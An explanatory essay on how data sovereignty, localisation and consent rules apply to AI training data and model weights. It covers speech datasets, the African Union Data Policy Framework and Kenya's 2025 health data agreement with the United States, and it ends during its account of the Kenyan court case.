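# Data sovereignty laws and control over AI training data

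## What the laws regulate and how models use data

Data sovereignty is the claim that data falls under the authority of the state it comes from or passes through. The term came into use in the early 2000s, when governments saw the internet carrying information beyond their control. *Mana Raraunga*, a guide from New Zealand's national academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi, links the first laws that kept data within national borders to the same concern. Many states now regulate the grounds on which an organisation may use personal data, where it must store that data and when it may send it abroad. Indigenous data sovereignty is a parallel claim by Indigenous peoples that each people collectively governs data about its members, language, lands and knowledge.

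Legislators wrote most of these rules with records in mind, such as health files and customer databases. Machine learning uses records to produce a model, which people can copy and run without the records. It is much less clear whether a rule about data gives anyone control over the model.

### A recorded voice

In 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a family of automatic speech recognition (ASR) models that turn speech into text in more than 1,600 languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how local organisations found and paid native speakers of under-served languages to record themselves talking, ideally for an hour each. The speakers answered interview-like prompts, such as whether a few close friends are better than many acquaintances. One person began by imagining life as a bird and ended up describing how the local birds nest. The speakers or typists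 transcribed the recordings, and Meta trained its models on the resulting data, about 3,350 hours of speech in 348 languages.

Meta then published the recordings and the models. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, lists the recordings under a licence that requires only credit, and the models under a similarly permissive one. Anyone in any country can now use the talk about nesting birds to train a product.

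### Where the file sits and whose law reaches it

Data residency is where data is stored and processed, whether a law, a contract or convenience determines the location. New Zealand's health ministry, for example, chose to keep its Covid-19 immunisation register on a cloud service in Sydney. Data localisation is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country. Russia imposes this duty on cloud services that hold its citizens' data. A transfer rule lets personal data leave a jurisdiction only if a condition is met first. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one such condition is that the receiving country protects personal data to a comparable standard.

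Data stored in one country can still be subject to another country's laws. Under the American Cloud Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data from a US company wherever the company stores it. As Royal Society Te Apārangi points out, New Zealand data on that company's servers in New Zealand is therefore subject to American law, and if the company moves the data to Australia, the laws of all three countries apply. The Government of Canada concluded in a white paper on cloud storage that a provider with foreign operations might have to obey a foreign warrant for government data, and that some foreign laws would allow the disclosure without notice to Ottawa. So a state can have complete data residency and still lack full sovereignty. ITIF's *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026), a think-tank critique of Canadian policy, objects that the official Canadian definition of sovereignty conflates who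 can access data, who administers the systems and which legal demands apply.

The meaning of "data sovereignty" depends on whose sovereignty is meant. Usually, it means that data is subject to the law of the country that stores it. In the Indigenous sense, data is subject to the law of the nation it came from, which can be an iwi (a Māori tribe). The African Union has its own definitions.

### Permission to use it

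Data protection laws also require a legal basis for processing personal data. The GDPR lists six, including consent, where a person agrees to a specific use, and legitimate interests, where a company weighs its own interest against people's rights. A company that relies on legitimate interests can train on personal data without asking permission, though people may object. The data protection authority, the public regulator that enforces the law, can dispute the company's assessment, but usually after the company has made it.

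Even when people are asked for consent, it covers only the uses listed on the form. Wong, Wong She and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research*, interviewed five Cantonese-speaking elders in New Zealand, who agreed to the use of their interviews in podcasts, teaching resources, documentaries and publications. The elders kept the intellectual property. One chose to release the audio only after death, and another wanted it open to all without further permission. The team used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to make a first transcript and did not train any model on the interviews. But the audio will go to a public archive, and it is unclear whether consent to podcasts covers a company that downloads the archive to build a model.

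Older recordings may have no consent forms. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) tests transcription software on interviews recorded in the 1970s and 1980s without consent agreements. The interviewer, who owns the collection and is the only person recorded who is still living, let commercial services transcribe the tapes on terms that exclude training. The people interviewed had no part in setting that condition.

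Enforcing any condition on a dataset's use requires knowing what is in it. Provenance is the record of where a dataset came from, who made it and on what terms others may use it. Meta's commissioned speech data has better provenance than most, but when Meta had speakers check samples in 206 of the languages, they found wrong language labels in 20. Such errors make it hard for a community to object to the use of its language, because the label names a different one.

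### From recordings to weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The training software sets the model a task and adjusts the weights slightly after each attempt to improve the next one. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses very large collections of data and does not require human labelling. Meta pretrained Omnilingual ASR on 4.3 million hours of speech. The software hid stretches of the recordings, and the model had to pick out the missing sound from among 100 wrong candidates. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset to fit the model to one task, language or field. Meta fine-tuned Omnilingual ASR on speech with transcripts.

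The recordings commissioned from paid, willing speakers were added last and come to less than 0.1 percent of the pretraining hours. The rest came from public datasets, partners, licensed material and a large internal collection, and nobody identified the language of 460,000 of those hours. According to the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, Meta has published the weights but only a small fraction of the training data, so outsiders cannot inspect most of it.

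A speech model's weights take up far less space than its training data. Uncompressed audio in the usual format for these models, 16,000 two-byte samples a second, takes about 115 megabytes an hour, so 4.3 million hours fill roughly 500 terabytes. The largest pretrained model in the family has about 6.5 billion weights, which fill 13 gigabytes at two bytes each. The weights therefore cannot be a copy of the recordings, though models do memorise fragments of their training data. The weights can be sent across a border in minutes, and a rule about where the recordings are stored does not cover them.

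A law can restrict the distribution of data without preventing the release of a model trained on it. Copyright prevents Sweden's National Library from distributing its collection of radio broadcasts, so researchers have to use the audio at the library's laboratory in Stockholm. Yet anyone may download VoxRex, the speech model that the library trained on those broadcasts (*Hearing voices at the National Library*, 2022). The library chose to publish the model, and nothing suggests that this harmed anyone. Keeping the recordings on site while publishing the model would also satisfy a localisation law that covered only the recordings.

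Model weights can also be brought to the data. Anyone can download, run and fine-tune an open-weight model such as Whisper. *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa* (Duart, Fonseca and Chacón, 2026) describes fine-tuning a small version of Whisper on 32 minutes of Baniwa, an Indigenous language of the north-western Amazon. The recordings were 1,373 clips, mostly single words, from a dictionary project. The best version had a word error rate of 37.5 percent on a check set of about 70 clips. It transcribes poorly and nobody has tried it on conversation, but the experiment shows how little material fine-tuning needs. The researchers keep the recordings closed for reasons of ownership and community access, and anyone who wants them needs permission from the custodians. The paper states no terms for the new weights, and its entry under "consent to participate" is "Not applicable",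 presumably because the recordings already existed.

### Storage, circulation and learning

*Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap by separating three layers at which an artists' collective can govern its work. Storage covers where files are kept and who can access them. Circulation covers the terms on which files are shared, including credit, payment and the right to withdraw. For example, an archive of North Sámi interviews requires a special agreement before anyone downloads it, according to *North Sámi Dialect Identification with Self-supervised Speech Models* (2023). Learning covers who may train a model, on which data and under what conditions, and who then holds and governs the model.

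Localisation laws regulate where data is stored, and transfer rules regulate how it circulates. Consent applies to training, but it only settles whether a person's work is used. Governing the resulting model requires repeated decisions about who may use, change, share or retire it. Perry and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of singing that the Serpentine, a London gallery, built with 15 British choirs. The gallery appointed a data steward, took legal advice and obtained the choirs' agreement to training. The choirs still have no say over who may build on the model, how others may share it or what happens to it after the show.

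The difference matters most when people want to withdraw their work. Members of the TRANSFER Data Trust, an artists' cooperative, can pull their work from its shared archive, but they have no equivalent way to remove it from a trained model. Deleting a recording does not change the model's weights. To remove the recording's influence, the developer has to retrain the model without it, apply an "unlearning" method that approximates retraining with less computation, or destroy the model.

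A model can also be trained remotely without moving the data. In federated learning, each device computes an update to the model from its own data and sends only the update to a central server, which merges the updates into one model. Google's phone keyboard works this way. The personal data never leaves the phone, which is the strictest form of data residency, but whoever runs the server keeps the model, and the phone's owner has no say over it. A foreign company could train a model across a country's hospitals in the same way.

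Perry and colleagues base their argument on a handful of art projects, so their work does not show how common the pattern is. Their distinction between circulation and learning is also less clear than it seems, because a licence on the data can forbid training or impose terms on the resulting model. They discuss one such device, Creative Commons' preference signals, which can be used to ask that a model trained on a work be open to all, but object that a signal binds only those who choose to honour it. Some communities have gone further and written their own licences. The three layers do not settle whether such terms can be enforced against a company that ignores them.

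### Five powers and three possible holders

Real control over a model that others train on one's data would consist of five powers:

- to know that the training takes place;
- to refuse it;
- to set conditions on the training and on the model;
- to withdraw later, with effect on the model as well as the stored file;
- to share in the gains, whether as money or as a tool that works in one's own language.

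Meta's speech projects vary in how well they do on this list. For an earlier set of models, Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, gathered readings of the New Testament from websites and built systems that transcribe and speak more than a thousand languages. They consulted Christian ethicists and concluded that most Christians would not consider the text too sacred for this use. Pine (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, objects that Meta released synthetic voices in four Indigenous languages of Canada without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used. Pine wrote the statement with the First Peoples' Cultural Council of British Columbia and the Endangered Languages Project. By that account, the readers had none of the first four powers, and their only possible gain was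 the use of a free model.

The speakers whom Meta's partners recruited for the 2025 models were paid and could refuse by declining the job. After that they had no further control, because the licence requires little more than credit and nobody can recall the copies. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that others could use the models for surveillance or unwanted moderation. They also acknowledge that the offer of money may pressure some people into taking part, although they did not see this happen.

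These powers could belong to an individual, a community or a state, and the choice changes the outcome. Data protection law mostly favours the individual. Yet nearly every recording in the 2023 collection had a single reader, so one person's consent would have been enough to train a machine to speak a language shared by thousands. New Zealand's Privacy Act does not provide for group rights. Pine and the two organisations want communities to own the data and the models outright. It may then be unclear who speaks for a community, so under the statement, companies should check that the speakers they deal with have a mandate.

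A state can refuse a foreign company far more effectively than a village can, but it can also hand over the villagers' data on their behalf or train a model on it against their wishes. A community that shares a language can also span several countries. Baniwa has speakers in Brazil, Colombia and Venezuela, so three governments could each claim authority over recordings that the Baniwa might regard as theirs alone.

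Do the laws of Africa, Europe, Brazil, South Korea, China, the United States, India and New Zealand give communities the five powers, or do they leave those powers with individuals and governments, or with nobody? Do residency rules move fine-tuning to actors who answer to fewer people?

A rule that keeps health records or speech data in the country stops a foreign laboratory from copying them, but the laboratory's open-weight model can still come in. Anyone with access to the data can then fine-tune the model on it, whether a ministry, a hospital's contractor or a two-person company. Regulators and journalists in many countries watch large developers, while a contractor may have one client and no published policy. But a local body could also be more accountable, since local courts and voters can reach it more easily than a company abroad. The effect on accountability depends on who already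 has access to the data in each country and who can make them explain what they did with it.

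## The African Union Data Policy Framework

The African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022) gives Africa's 55 states a common policy on data sovereignty without taking away any of their authority over data. It advises governments on how to regulate all data, whether personal, industrial or public. The Executive Council, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, endorsed it in February 2022. Two years earlier, the Council had asked the African Union Commission, the Union's secretariat, to draft it as part of a wider digital strategy. GIZ, the German government's development agency, and Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, supplied financial and technical support, and the Commission held an open online consultation.

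The African Union Data Policy Framework calls for data to move between African countries "as freely as possible" while each state keeps its sovereignty and its power to regulate. These aims are hard to combine, and much of the document is about reconciling them. It contains no rule on trained models.

### Advice that needs national law

The endorsement created no duty that a court could enforce. The African Legal Information Institute, which publishes African legal texts online, classifies the framework as a policy. It lists policies under soft law, which guides states without binding them as a treaty would.

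Governments carry out the framework through "domestication", the Union's term for turning continental policy into national law. The implementation plan has five phases, which can overlap. States adopt the framework, the Commission checks it against other African and international instruments, and regional bodies help with preconditions such as broadband. Each state then passes laws, sets up a data regulator and finds a budget. In the last phase, the Commission monitors progress and the states take part in international rule-making. The plan lists who leads each step but has no deadlines, and states face no penalty for doing nothing. A woman in Dakar whose voice ends up in a training set has no claim under the framework and depends on Senegalese law.

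The framework applies less directly to companies than to member states. Its principles apply mainly to member states and extend to partnerships, civil society groups and others in the digital economy, according to *The African Union's Data Policy Framework*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank.

### Weak and strong sovereignty

The framework defines data sovereignty in more than one way, and the definitions can place the same data under different countries' authority. Under the first, a state should protect and control data that people generate in the country or that passes through its internet infrastructure. A later passage on cross-border flows refers instead to the law of the country where the data resides. If someone records a voice in Ghana and stores the file in Ireland, Ghana has authority over it under the first definition and Ireland does under the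 second. The first also covers countries that the file merely crosses, so several states could claim it at once. The guiding principles emphasize a third element, the capacity of African countries to manage their own data, which a state can lack even if it has full legal authority.

The African Union Data Policy Framework takes its distinction between weak and strong data sovereignty from a 2014 paper by Polatin-Reuben and Wright. Weak data sovereignty is data protection led by the private sector with an emphasis on digital rights, while strong data sovereignty is control led by the state with an emphasis on national security. The labels are a little misleading because they describe how much the state does. A country with weak sovereignty in this sense may protect its citizens better than one with strong sovereignty.

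Where companies lead, a firm that collects speech to train AI largely sets its own terms, and people rely on their individual rights against it. Where the state leads, a ministry could refuse a foreign firm access to phone records and then let a domestic contractor train on them. The African Union does not choose between these approaches, neither of which puts a community in charge. It observes that states often exercise sovereignty through data protection laws and reciprocal protection agreements, and that both depend on states being able to enforce the standards in practice.

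### When to keep data at home

The African Union Data Policy Framework lists data localisation rules among Africa's weaknesses, arguing that local businesses and a single market need information to cross borders. It accepts that states have a right to regulate data in their own interest, including by stopping outsiders from unfairly exploiting local markets. But it says governments should weigh the costs and benefits before requiring local storage.

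The framework then mostly discusses the drawbacks of data localisation. Requiring data to be stored only in the country leaves it more exposed to cyberattacks and foreign surveillance, while requiring a local copy can be expensive for local companies. Some countries have far too few data centres for either. According to the framework, security depends on law, encryption and access controls, not on where the server is. It also argues that some states describe protectionist measures as sovereignty.

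The African Union also says that governments should evaluate localisation against potential harm to human rights. It does not specify the harms, but one possible harm is that a government able to seize every server holding its citizens' messages gains power over its critics. As safeguards, it recommends a risk assessment, consultation that includes civil society, and rules for clearly specified types of data. It gives Nigeria's localisation of certain financial data as one example.

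The African Union Data Policy Framework's advice on storing data locally is sensible, but its list of costs and benefits leaves out who may train on the local copy. The framework comes closest to this question when it recommends regional and continental infrastructure to host machine learning. Small countries could then share the cost, but whoever operates the shared facility could access data from many countries.

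### Three regimes for sending data abroad

The framework has a table of three kinds of rules for cross-border transfers of personal data, adapted from work by Ferracane and van der Marel and by the World Bank.

| Regime | How it works | Examples | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Companies follow voluntary industry standards and need little prior approval | United States, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC | Most flexible; suits trade in digital services | No guaranteed minimum of protection; people may not have consented |
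| Conditional | Data may leave once regulatory safeguards are in place | The EU's GDPR | Strong individual rights and clear rules; encourages states to set up an authority | Compliance costs and possible bottlenecks in trade |
| Limited | The government approves transfers and requires local storage or processing | China, Russia | Strong state control and national security | Strict approvals, and often localisation in effect |

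The African Union Data Policy Framework leaves the choice to each state, according to its development priorities. Its other recommendations lean towards the conditional regime. They include minimum standards for transfers, reciprocity between countries, common African criteria for deciding whether another country's protection is adequate, and the power for regulators to suspend transfers to countries that fall short.

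According to the table, all three regimes need interoperable systems and skilled institutions. An open regime needs a regulator who can hold companies to account after the fact, and a conditional one needs a regulator who can judge foreign laws. A government cannot make up for a weak regulator by choosing the strictest regime, because someone still has to review its applications.

Model weights may escape all three regimes, because a transfer rule covers them only if a regulator treats them as personal data. The African Union Data Policy Framework also mentions that much of the world's data traffic takes place within firms rather than between them. A multinational could collect data and train a model through a local subsidiary, then send the weights to its head office.

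### Low-risk training and consent

One recommendation, in the part on access to data and interoperability, addresses AI training directly. The African Union advises that restrictions on processing "need to be clearly articulated and limited" so that they do not interfere with low-risk processing, which might become increasingly central to large-scale AI training. A separate recommendation on intellectual property suggests adapting the law to let AI use data.

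These are hard to reconcile with the data protection principles in the same document, which include consent, legitimacy, limits on collection, a specified purpose and limits on later use. The framework also recommends that organisations collect as little personal data as possible. Pretraining uses as much data as a developer can get, for purposes that nobody can fully specify in advance. If regulators applied the principles strictly, they would stop a good deal of training.

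The recommendation on low-risk processing implies that some training should go ahead without fresh consent from each person, though it does not abolish consent or name a legal basis that could replace it. A government could use it to defend a broad reading of legitimate interests or a statutory exemption for developers. It could also read the recommendation narrowly, since the text does not define "low-risk". The framework adopts its list of sensitive data from the Malabo Convention, the Union's data protection treaty. The list covers health, religion, political opinion, race and sex life, and a cautious regulator could conclude that training on any of these is never low-risk.

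There is an argument for the permissive reading. The African Union Data Policy Framework describes "data deserts", where people do not use the services that generate training data, and warns that automated systems may discriminate against people missing from datasets. A speech recogniser, for example, does not work in a language it was not trained on. Strict consent rules might also favour large companies that already hold huge data collections over a start-up in Kigali that has none.

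A use of data that poses little risk to one speaker may still matter a great deal to everyone who shares the language, as with Meta's synthetic voices. The framework itself describes with approval how M-Pesa mobile money transactions in Kenya were reused to build credit profiles of smallholder farmers. This helped farmers who could not borrow from banks. But a profile that decides who gets a loan is hard to call low-risk, and customers had made the transactions for other purposes, such as sending money to relatives.

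The African Union Data Policy Framework also warns that consent may not mean much, because many people cannot read the terms and pressing a button under a long legal text may not be an informed act. It recommends that contracts in which people give up their digital rights should generally be unenforceable. For people who are paid to provide recordings or transcripts, such a rule could matter more than any consent form.

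The Framework also suggests an online portal where people could see when an organisation shared their personal data and with whom, so that they could object. This would serve the first of the five powers, the power to know. But the portal would depend on a regulator with the money to run it, and the Framework concedes that it may not cover public-interest sharing of anonymised or pseudonymised data. Developers often anonymise or pseudonymise training data. The African Union warns that data that seems anonymous today may become identifiable as computing improves.

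### Data trusts

If individual consent is a weak safeguard, someone else could negotiate on people's behalf. The framework recommends that governments explore data trusts. In an ordinary legal trust, one person holds property for the benefit of others and owes them a duty to manage it responsibly. In a data trust, a trustee would look after a collection of data for the people it concerns. The framework quotes the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, which defines a data trust as "independent, fiduciary stewardship of data".

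Suppose 5,000 patients put their records in a trust. A company that wanted to train a diagnostic model on them would have to deal with the trustee, who could ask what the model was for, refuse, charge a fee or require that local clinics get the model free. No single patient has the time or bargaining power to do this. The trustee could also use the contract to set conditions on the model's weights, which storage and transfer rules don't cover.

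The legal basis for these trusts is uncertain, however, because a trust manages property and the same document accepts that no recognised property right protects raw data. It cites a South African judgment that treated personal data as "owned" by the person it describes, but that case was a dispute between competitors over access to data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms* reports that Ghana is looking to write property rights over personal data into law. Such rights could give a trustee definite property to hold, but they could also make the data easier to sell, and a poor household might sell its rights outright for a small sum. The Open Data Institute's looser definition of a trust avoids the property question but leaves the trustee with only the powers the contracts provide.

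### Which communities

The African Union Data Policy Framework uses "data communities" to mean people and organisations who work with data, rather than language groups or villages. Its examples include iCow, an app for Kenyan dairy farmers, Ushahidi, whose software maps crowd-sourced reports of election problems, and two South African groups that build tools from open government data. The framework recommends that governments consult such communities, give them incentives and involve them in open data projects. Because these are communities of data users, a company that trains AI models could belong to one.

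The framework gives communities no rights of their own, though it comes close to the idea several times. It observes that privacy is usually treated as an individual right and an individual problem, and that community and collective rights may be important where the public interest is at stake. One recommendation asks data protection authorities to cooperate in protecting "individual and collective digital rights". But the framework does not explain what a collective right would contain, who would hold it or how a group could enforce it. It therefore provides no procedure for a people that wanted to refuse the use of its language in AI training.

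A footnote on genetic data goes further than anything in the main text. The African Union has been negotiating for other countries to treat digital genetic sequences as biological resources under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty that covers access to such resources and the sharing of benefits from them. The people who look after a plant could then claim part of the gain when a laboratory uses its digital sequence. The framework excludes the genetic data of identifiable people, which it treats as sensitive personal data. The Union has therefore already accepted that custodians can have a claim on data that describes no individual. It has not extended this idea to speech, stories or songs, although the reasoning would carry over quite well.

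### Withdrawal and a share in the gains

The African Union envisions regulators that could issue warnings, ban processing temporarily or permanently, suspend data transfers abroad and help people who have suffered damage get compensation. A ban would stop a company from continuing to train on someone's records. The framework does not mention deleting or retraining an existing model.

The African Union Data Policy Framework focuses mainly on the state when it discusses the gains from data. It argues that every country is entitled to tax the profits that global platforms make from its residents, largely by selling their personal data. It also proposes a public data fund and a regional store of transaction data, and calls for local firms to take part when governments buy foreign cloud services. Tax revenue could pay for schools in the places the data came from, but it could equally pay for something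 else, and the people whose data earned it would have no particular claim to it.

### The treaties and the AI strategy

Three other African Union instruments surround the framework, two of them treaties.

In 2014 the African Union adopted the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, usually called the Malabo Convention after the capital of Equatorial Guinea, where it was adopted. The treaty requires each party to pass a data protection law and set up an independent authority. It also bars the transfer of personal data outside the Union unless the receiving country protects the data adequately or the authority gives permission. The convention needed fifteen ratifications to take effect, little more than a quarter of the membership, and reached that number only in 2023. It binds only the states that have ratified it. The African Union Data Policy Framework, written in 2022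 before the convention was in force, urges the remaining states to ratify it and suggests additional protocols to update it.

The second treaty is the African Continental Free Trade Area's Protocol on Digital Trade, which the Union adopted in February 2024. The 2022 framework had anticipated it as an e-commerce agreement. Its general rule is that parties let data cross their borders for digital trade, with exceptions for public policy and security.

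The Continental AI Strategy is a plan that the African Union's Executive Council approved in July 2024, according to *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* by Akana and King'ori. They expect data protection laws to play a key part in how African states regulate AI. The OECD's *AU Data Policy Framework*, an entry in its database of AI policies, describes a five-year implementation period.

Together, the two treaties would create an open market for data within Africa and control transfers out of it, and the framework would help states write laws consistent with both. But a state can join one treaty without the other, and the controls on transfers out of Africa cover only personal data. A foreign company with an office in one African country could gather data from several others under the trade rules, train a model there and take it home.

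### Laws and regulators

All of this depends on national law. The 2022 framework estimated that 32 of the 55 member states had some form of regulation aimed mainly at protecting personal data. *Operationalizing Comprehensive Data Governance in Africa* (Okolo, 2024) put the number at 38, and Pollicy (2025), a Ugandan civic technology organisation, put it at 74 percent, or about 40 countries. The three sources may not define a data protection law in the same way, but the upward trend is clear enough. By Pollicy's figure, roughly a quarter of African states still have no such law.

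These figures count statutes, which need authorities to enforce them. In 2022 the African Union gave no number for working authorities, but it listed among the continent's weaknesses that there were few authorities and that many lacked money or full powers. Three years later, Pollicy still found enforcement weak and some of the laws too general to deal with the risks of AI. A count of laws therefore overstates how many Africans could get a regulator to investigate a training dataset.

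Governments are meanwhile using these laws to regulate AI. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026) summarises a Future of Privacy Forum report on seven countries that have put AI rules into new or revised data protection laws instead of waiting for a separate AI act. Angola's proposal is the most relevant to training. It would restrict data scraping (the automated copying of material from websites) and require organisations involved in AI to manage data in ways that prevent discrimination. A limit on scraping would give people some power to refuse the use of their data in pretraining, where they usually have none, but it would be hard to enforce against a scraper in another country.

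Separate AI policies are also spreading. Mauritius published Africa's first national AI strategy in 2018, and more than a dozen states have followed with policies of some kind, according to allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), an analysis by Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u. Kenya and Ethiopia have draft AI laws. Yilma and Mutung'u argue against copying the European model.

*Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, examines how far African governments are writing their own rules. Published on 25 November 2026 by the European Centre for Development Policy Management (ECDPM), a think tank, it maps data protection laws, data strategies and AI policies in every region of the continent. It finds that progress is uneven and that governments still pay too little attention to how far AI policy and data policy depend on each other. It also traces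 outside pressures, including the reach of the GDPR and the EU's AI Act beyond Europe, and the rivalry between the United States and China. The 2022 framework shows European influence too, and not only through GIZ's support. Its preference for conditional transfers and adequacy tests resembles the GDPR, but its attention to data trusts, group interests and tax goes well beyond it.

### Follow-up since 2022

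The framework left the African Union to build, among other things, a mechanism for cross-border data flows and a common scheme for categorising and sharing data. The news agency Panapress has reported on a workshop about follow-up frameworks, held with support from Germany and the European Union. These follow-ups do not seem to have gained much standing so far. When the Union's public health agency, Africa CDC, named the instruments behind its own new framework in October 2026, it mentioned the Malabo Convention, the 2022 framework and the earlier digital strategy but none of the follow-ups, though the list may have been incomplete.

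Regional bodies are working on their own versions. The eleven members of the Economic Community of Central African States validated a data governance framework in Brazzaville on 19 and 20 October 2026, according to UNECA's *ECCAS validates regional data governance framework to advance digital integration* (2026). allAfrica's *Vers un cadre commun de gouvernance des données en Afrique centrale* (2026) describes the framework's purpose as making cross-border data flows secure and supporting the regional digital economy. However, the Future of Privacy Forum judges that regional economic communities have had minimal influence on national data laws.

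The Union has moved fastest on health. On 22 October 2026 Africa CDC announced that member states had validated a continental health data governance framework, after consultations that began in 2025. The announcement, carried in allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026), describes a federated approach in which countries share information across borders while keeping oversight of their national systems. Validation means that government representatives have agreed on the text, subject to amendments. Africa CDC will now finalise it and expects African Union bodies to consider it in 2027. Each state would then have to implement it, as with the 2022 framework.

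Africa CDC's director-general, Jean Kaseya, said that the framework "puts governments in the lead". This gives sovereignty to the state, and it could help ministries that have had to accept foreign donors' terms. Africa CDC cites Kenya, where a health data agreement with the United States has gone to court, among its examples of progress. The benefit to patients is less clear. The announcement promises common safeguards and describes AI as both an opportunity and a source of bias, but it contains no rule on training. A federated system would not settle whether patient records may be used for training either, since federated learning can train a model without any record leaving its country.

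### Shared flows or national control

In *Cross-border data flows in Africa*, Musoni, Karkare and Teevan (2024) argue for harmonised data flows because Africa's free trade area and AI development both need data that people can use and share across borders. Member states endorse this at the African Union but apply the policies inconsistently, and some adopt localisation rules that work against them. Drawing on cases from Senegal, Nigeria and Mozambique, Musoni and colleagues attribute this gap to differences in political ideology, economic conditions and security concerns. They want governments to align their policies with the continental ones, with help from the EU.

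The African Union Data Policy Framework (2022) also argues that many African markets are too small to support a data industry alone, and that separate rules in each country raise costs most for the small local firms that governments hope to encourage. Multinationals can more easily pay for legal advice in all 55 member states.

The African Union Data Policy Framework can also be used to argue for national control. It describes a global market in which a few American companies dominate and African countries have mostly accepted standards set by others. It warns that trade partners press African governments both to let data flow and to recognise intellectual property rights over it, so that the data may end up "both exploited and appropriated". This gives governments some reason to keep data within their borders until they can bargain. Free movement of data within Africa would not shut out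 the large companies, since they already operate there. It would also send data to countries without a data protection law, unless contracts filled the gap.

Much of the dispute over open data flows and localisation is about enforcement, where the two sides are closer than they look. Open flows are dangerous if a neighbouring country's regulator does not function. But localisation rules also need a working regulator, and a state that cannot supervise data transfers is unlikely to supervise domestic contractors either.

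AI training is another reason for caution about sending data abroad, though neither the 2022 framework nor the summary of Musoni and colleagues' paper makes this argument. A regulator can order a company to delete records that it sent abroad improperly, but deleting them does not undo any training on them. It would therefore make sense to regulate data sent abroad for training more strictly than data sent abroad to complete a purchase. The framework's advice to write rules for specific types and uses of data would allow this, although its recommendation on low-risk processing weighs against it.

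Harmonisation is especially appealing for languages that cross borders, such as Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers in Nigeria and Niger. With shared rules, a developer could combine recordings from both countries, while strict localisation in either would split the collection and probably produce a worse speech recogniser. Under either approach, the two governments and the developer would set the terms. Hausa speakers as a group have no formal role under the African Union's framework, and some African-language projects have adopted their own licences instead.

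## Kenya's health data agreement with the United States

Kenya has a data protection law and an authority that enforces it, as the African Union wants every member state to have. It also has a statute on digital health records. In December 2025 its government agreed to share data from the national health system with the United States for seven years, as part of a deal that pays for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment. On 8 December 2026 the High Court declared the arrangement unconstitutional.

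Kenya's negotiators obtained many of the clauses that data sovereignty campaigners ask for, including state ownership of the data and precedence for Kenyan law. These clauses give sovereignty over the data to the Kenyan state, and patients depend on the government to use that power on their behalf.

### What the two governments signed

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) ran American health programmes in Kenya for decades, until the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025. The State Department then began negotiating health deals with one government at a time under its America First Global Health Strategy. Kenya was the first to sign. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and Musalia Mudavadi, Kenya's prime cabinet secretary, signed a five-year framework in Washington on 4 December 2025. The two governments concluded a separate data sharing agreement the same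 day.

Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026) puts the deal at $1.6 billion, while ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) puts it at $2.45 billion. The lower figure is the American contribution, and the higher one adds about $850 million that Kenya promised to spend from its own budget. The funding tables that the Governments of the United States and Kenya attached to the *Cooperation Framework* (2025) are consistent with this. American funding falls from $414 million in 2026 to $161 million in 2030, for a total of $1.63 billion, including the US government's own running costs and audits. Kenya's extra spending rises to 50 billion shillings a year by the end of the agreement. If Kenya spends less than it promised, the United States plans to cut its own share dollar for dollar.

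The American money includes $175 million for data systems. Part of it would improve TaifaCare, the government's hospital record software, which Kenya planned to extend from 1,500 public facilities to 8,000 public and church-run ones by 2028. The two governments also planned to support AI for disease surveillance, machine learning to help clinicians make decisions, and AI forecasts of medicine supplies. The plan therefore probably included training models on Kenyan health data from the start, though the framework does not name who would build them.

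### Two suspensions and an appeal

The dispute began before the signing. According to the legal researcher Shirley Genga in JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US*, the whistleblower Nelson Amenya posted an apparent American model agreement on 2 December and warned that it would open Kenya's entire health database to the United States under American law. Ministers, the US embassy and President William Ruto replied that Kenya would share only aggregated data, but the government did not publish the text until 8 December.

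Two petitions reached the High Court that week. On 11 December, in a case brought by the Consumer Federation of Kenya (COFEK), Justice Bahati Mwamuye suspended the framework only "insofar as it provides for or facilitates the transfer" or sharing of medical, epidemiological or sensitive personal health data, allAfrica reported. On 19 December, in a case brought by Senator Okiya Omtatah, Justice Chacha Mwita halted the whole framework. JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* lists Omtatah's complaints, which included data protection and the lack of public participation and parliamentary approval.

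Mwamuye's order would have let medicines arrive while the data stayed in Kenya. That arrangement probably could not have lasted long, since Kenya had accepted in the framework that the plan would continue only if it provided the data requested for reporting. Munga and Mosero (2026) point out in *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the United States releases funds according to measured results, so funding depends on health data.

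The attorney general went to the Court of Appeal in January 2026. Three judges set aside Mwita's order on 12 May and gave their reasons in October, according to allAfrica. They held that the public interest in treatment outweighed the risk of letting the deal proceed while the case continued. They wrote that people who relied on the deal for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria drugs could die, and that resources might go elsewhere before the courts had finished. The government put the number of Kenyans affected at about 1.4 million and warned that interrupted treatment could breed drug resistance. Under the framework, the United States was to pay 28,668 frontline health workers in 2026 and buy about $95 million of medicines, tests, mosquito nets and similar supplies.

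Omtatah and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional law group, opposed the government, arguing that it had already raised its own funding to cover possible gaps. The judges did not rule on whether the deal was constitutional and stressed that no court had yet found it unconstitutional. It is unclear whether Mwamuye's narrower order on data transfers survived, because the appeal concerned Mwita's order.

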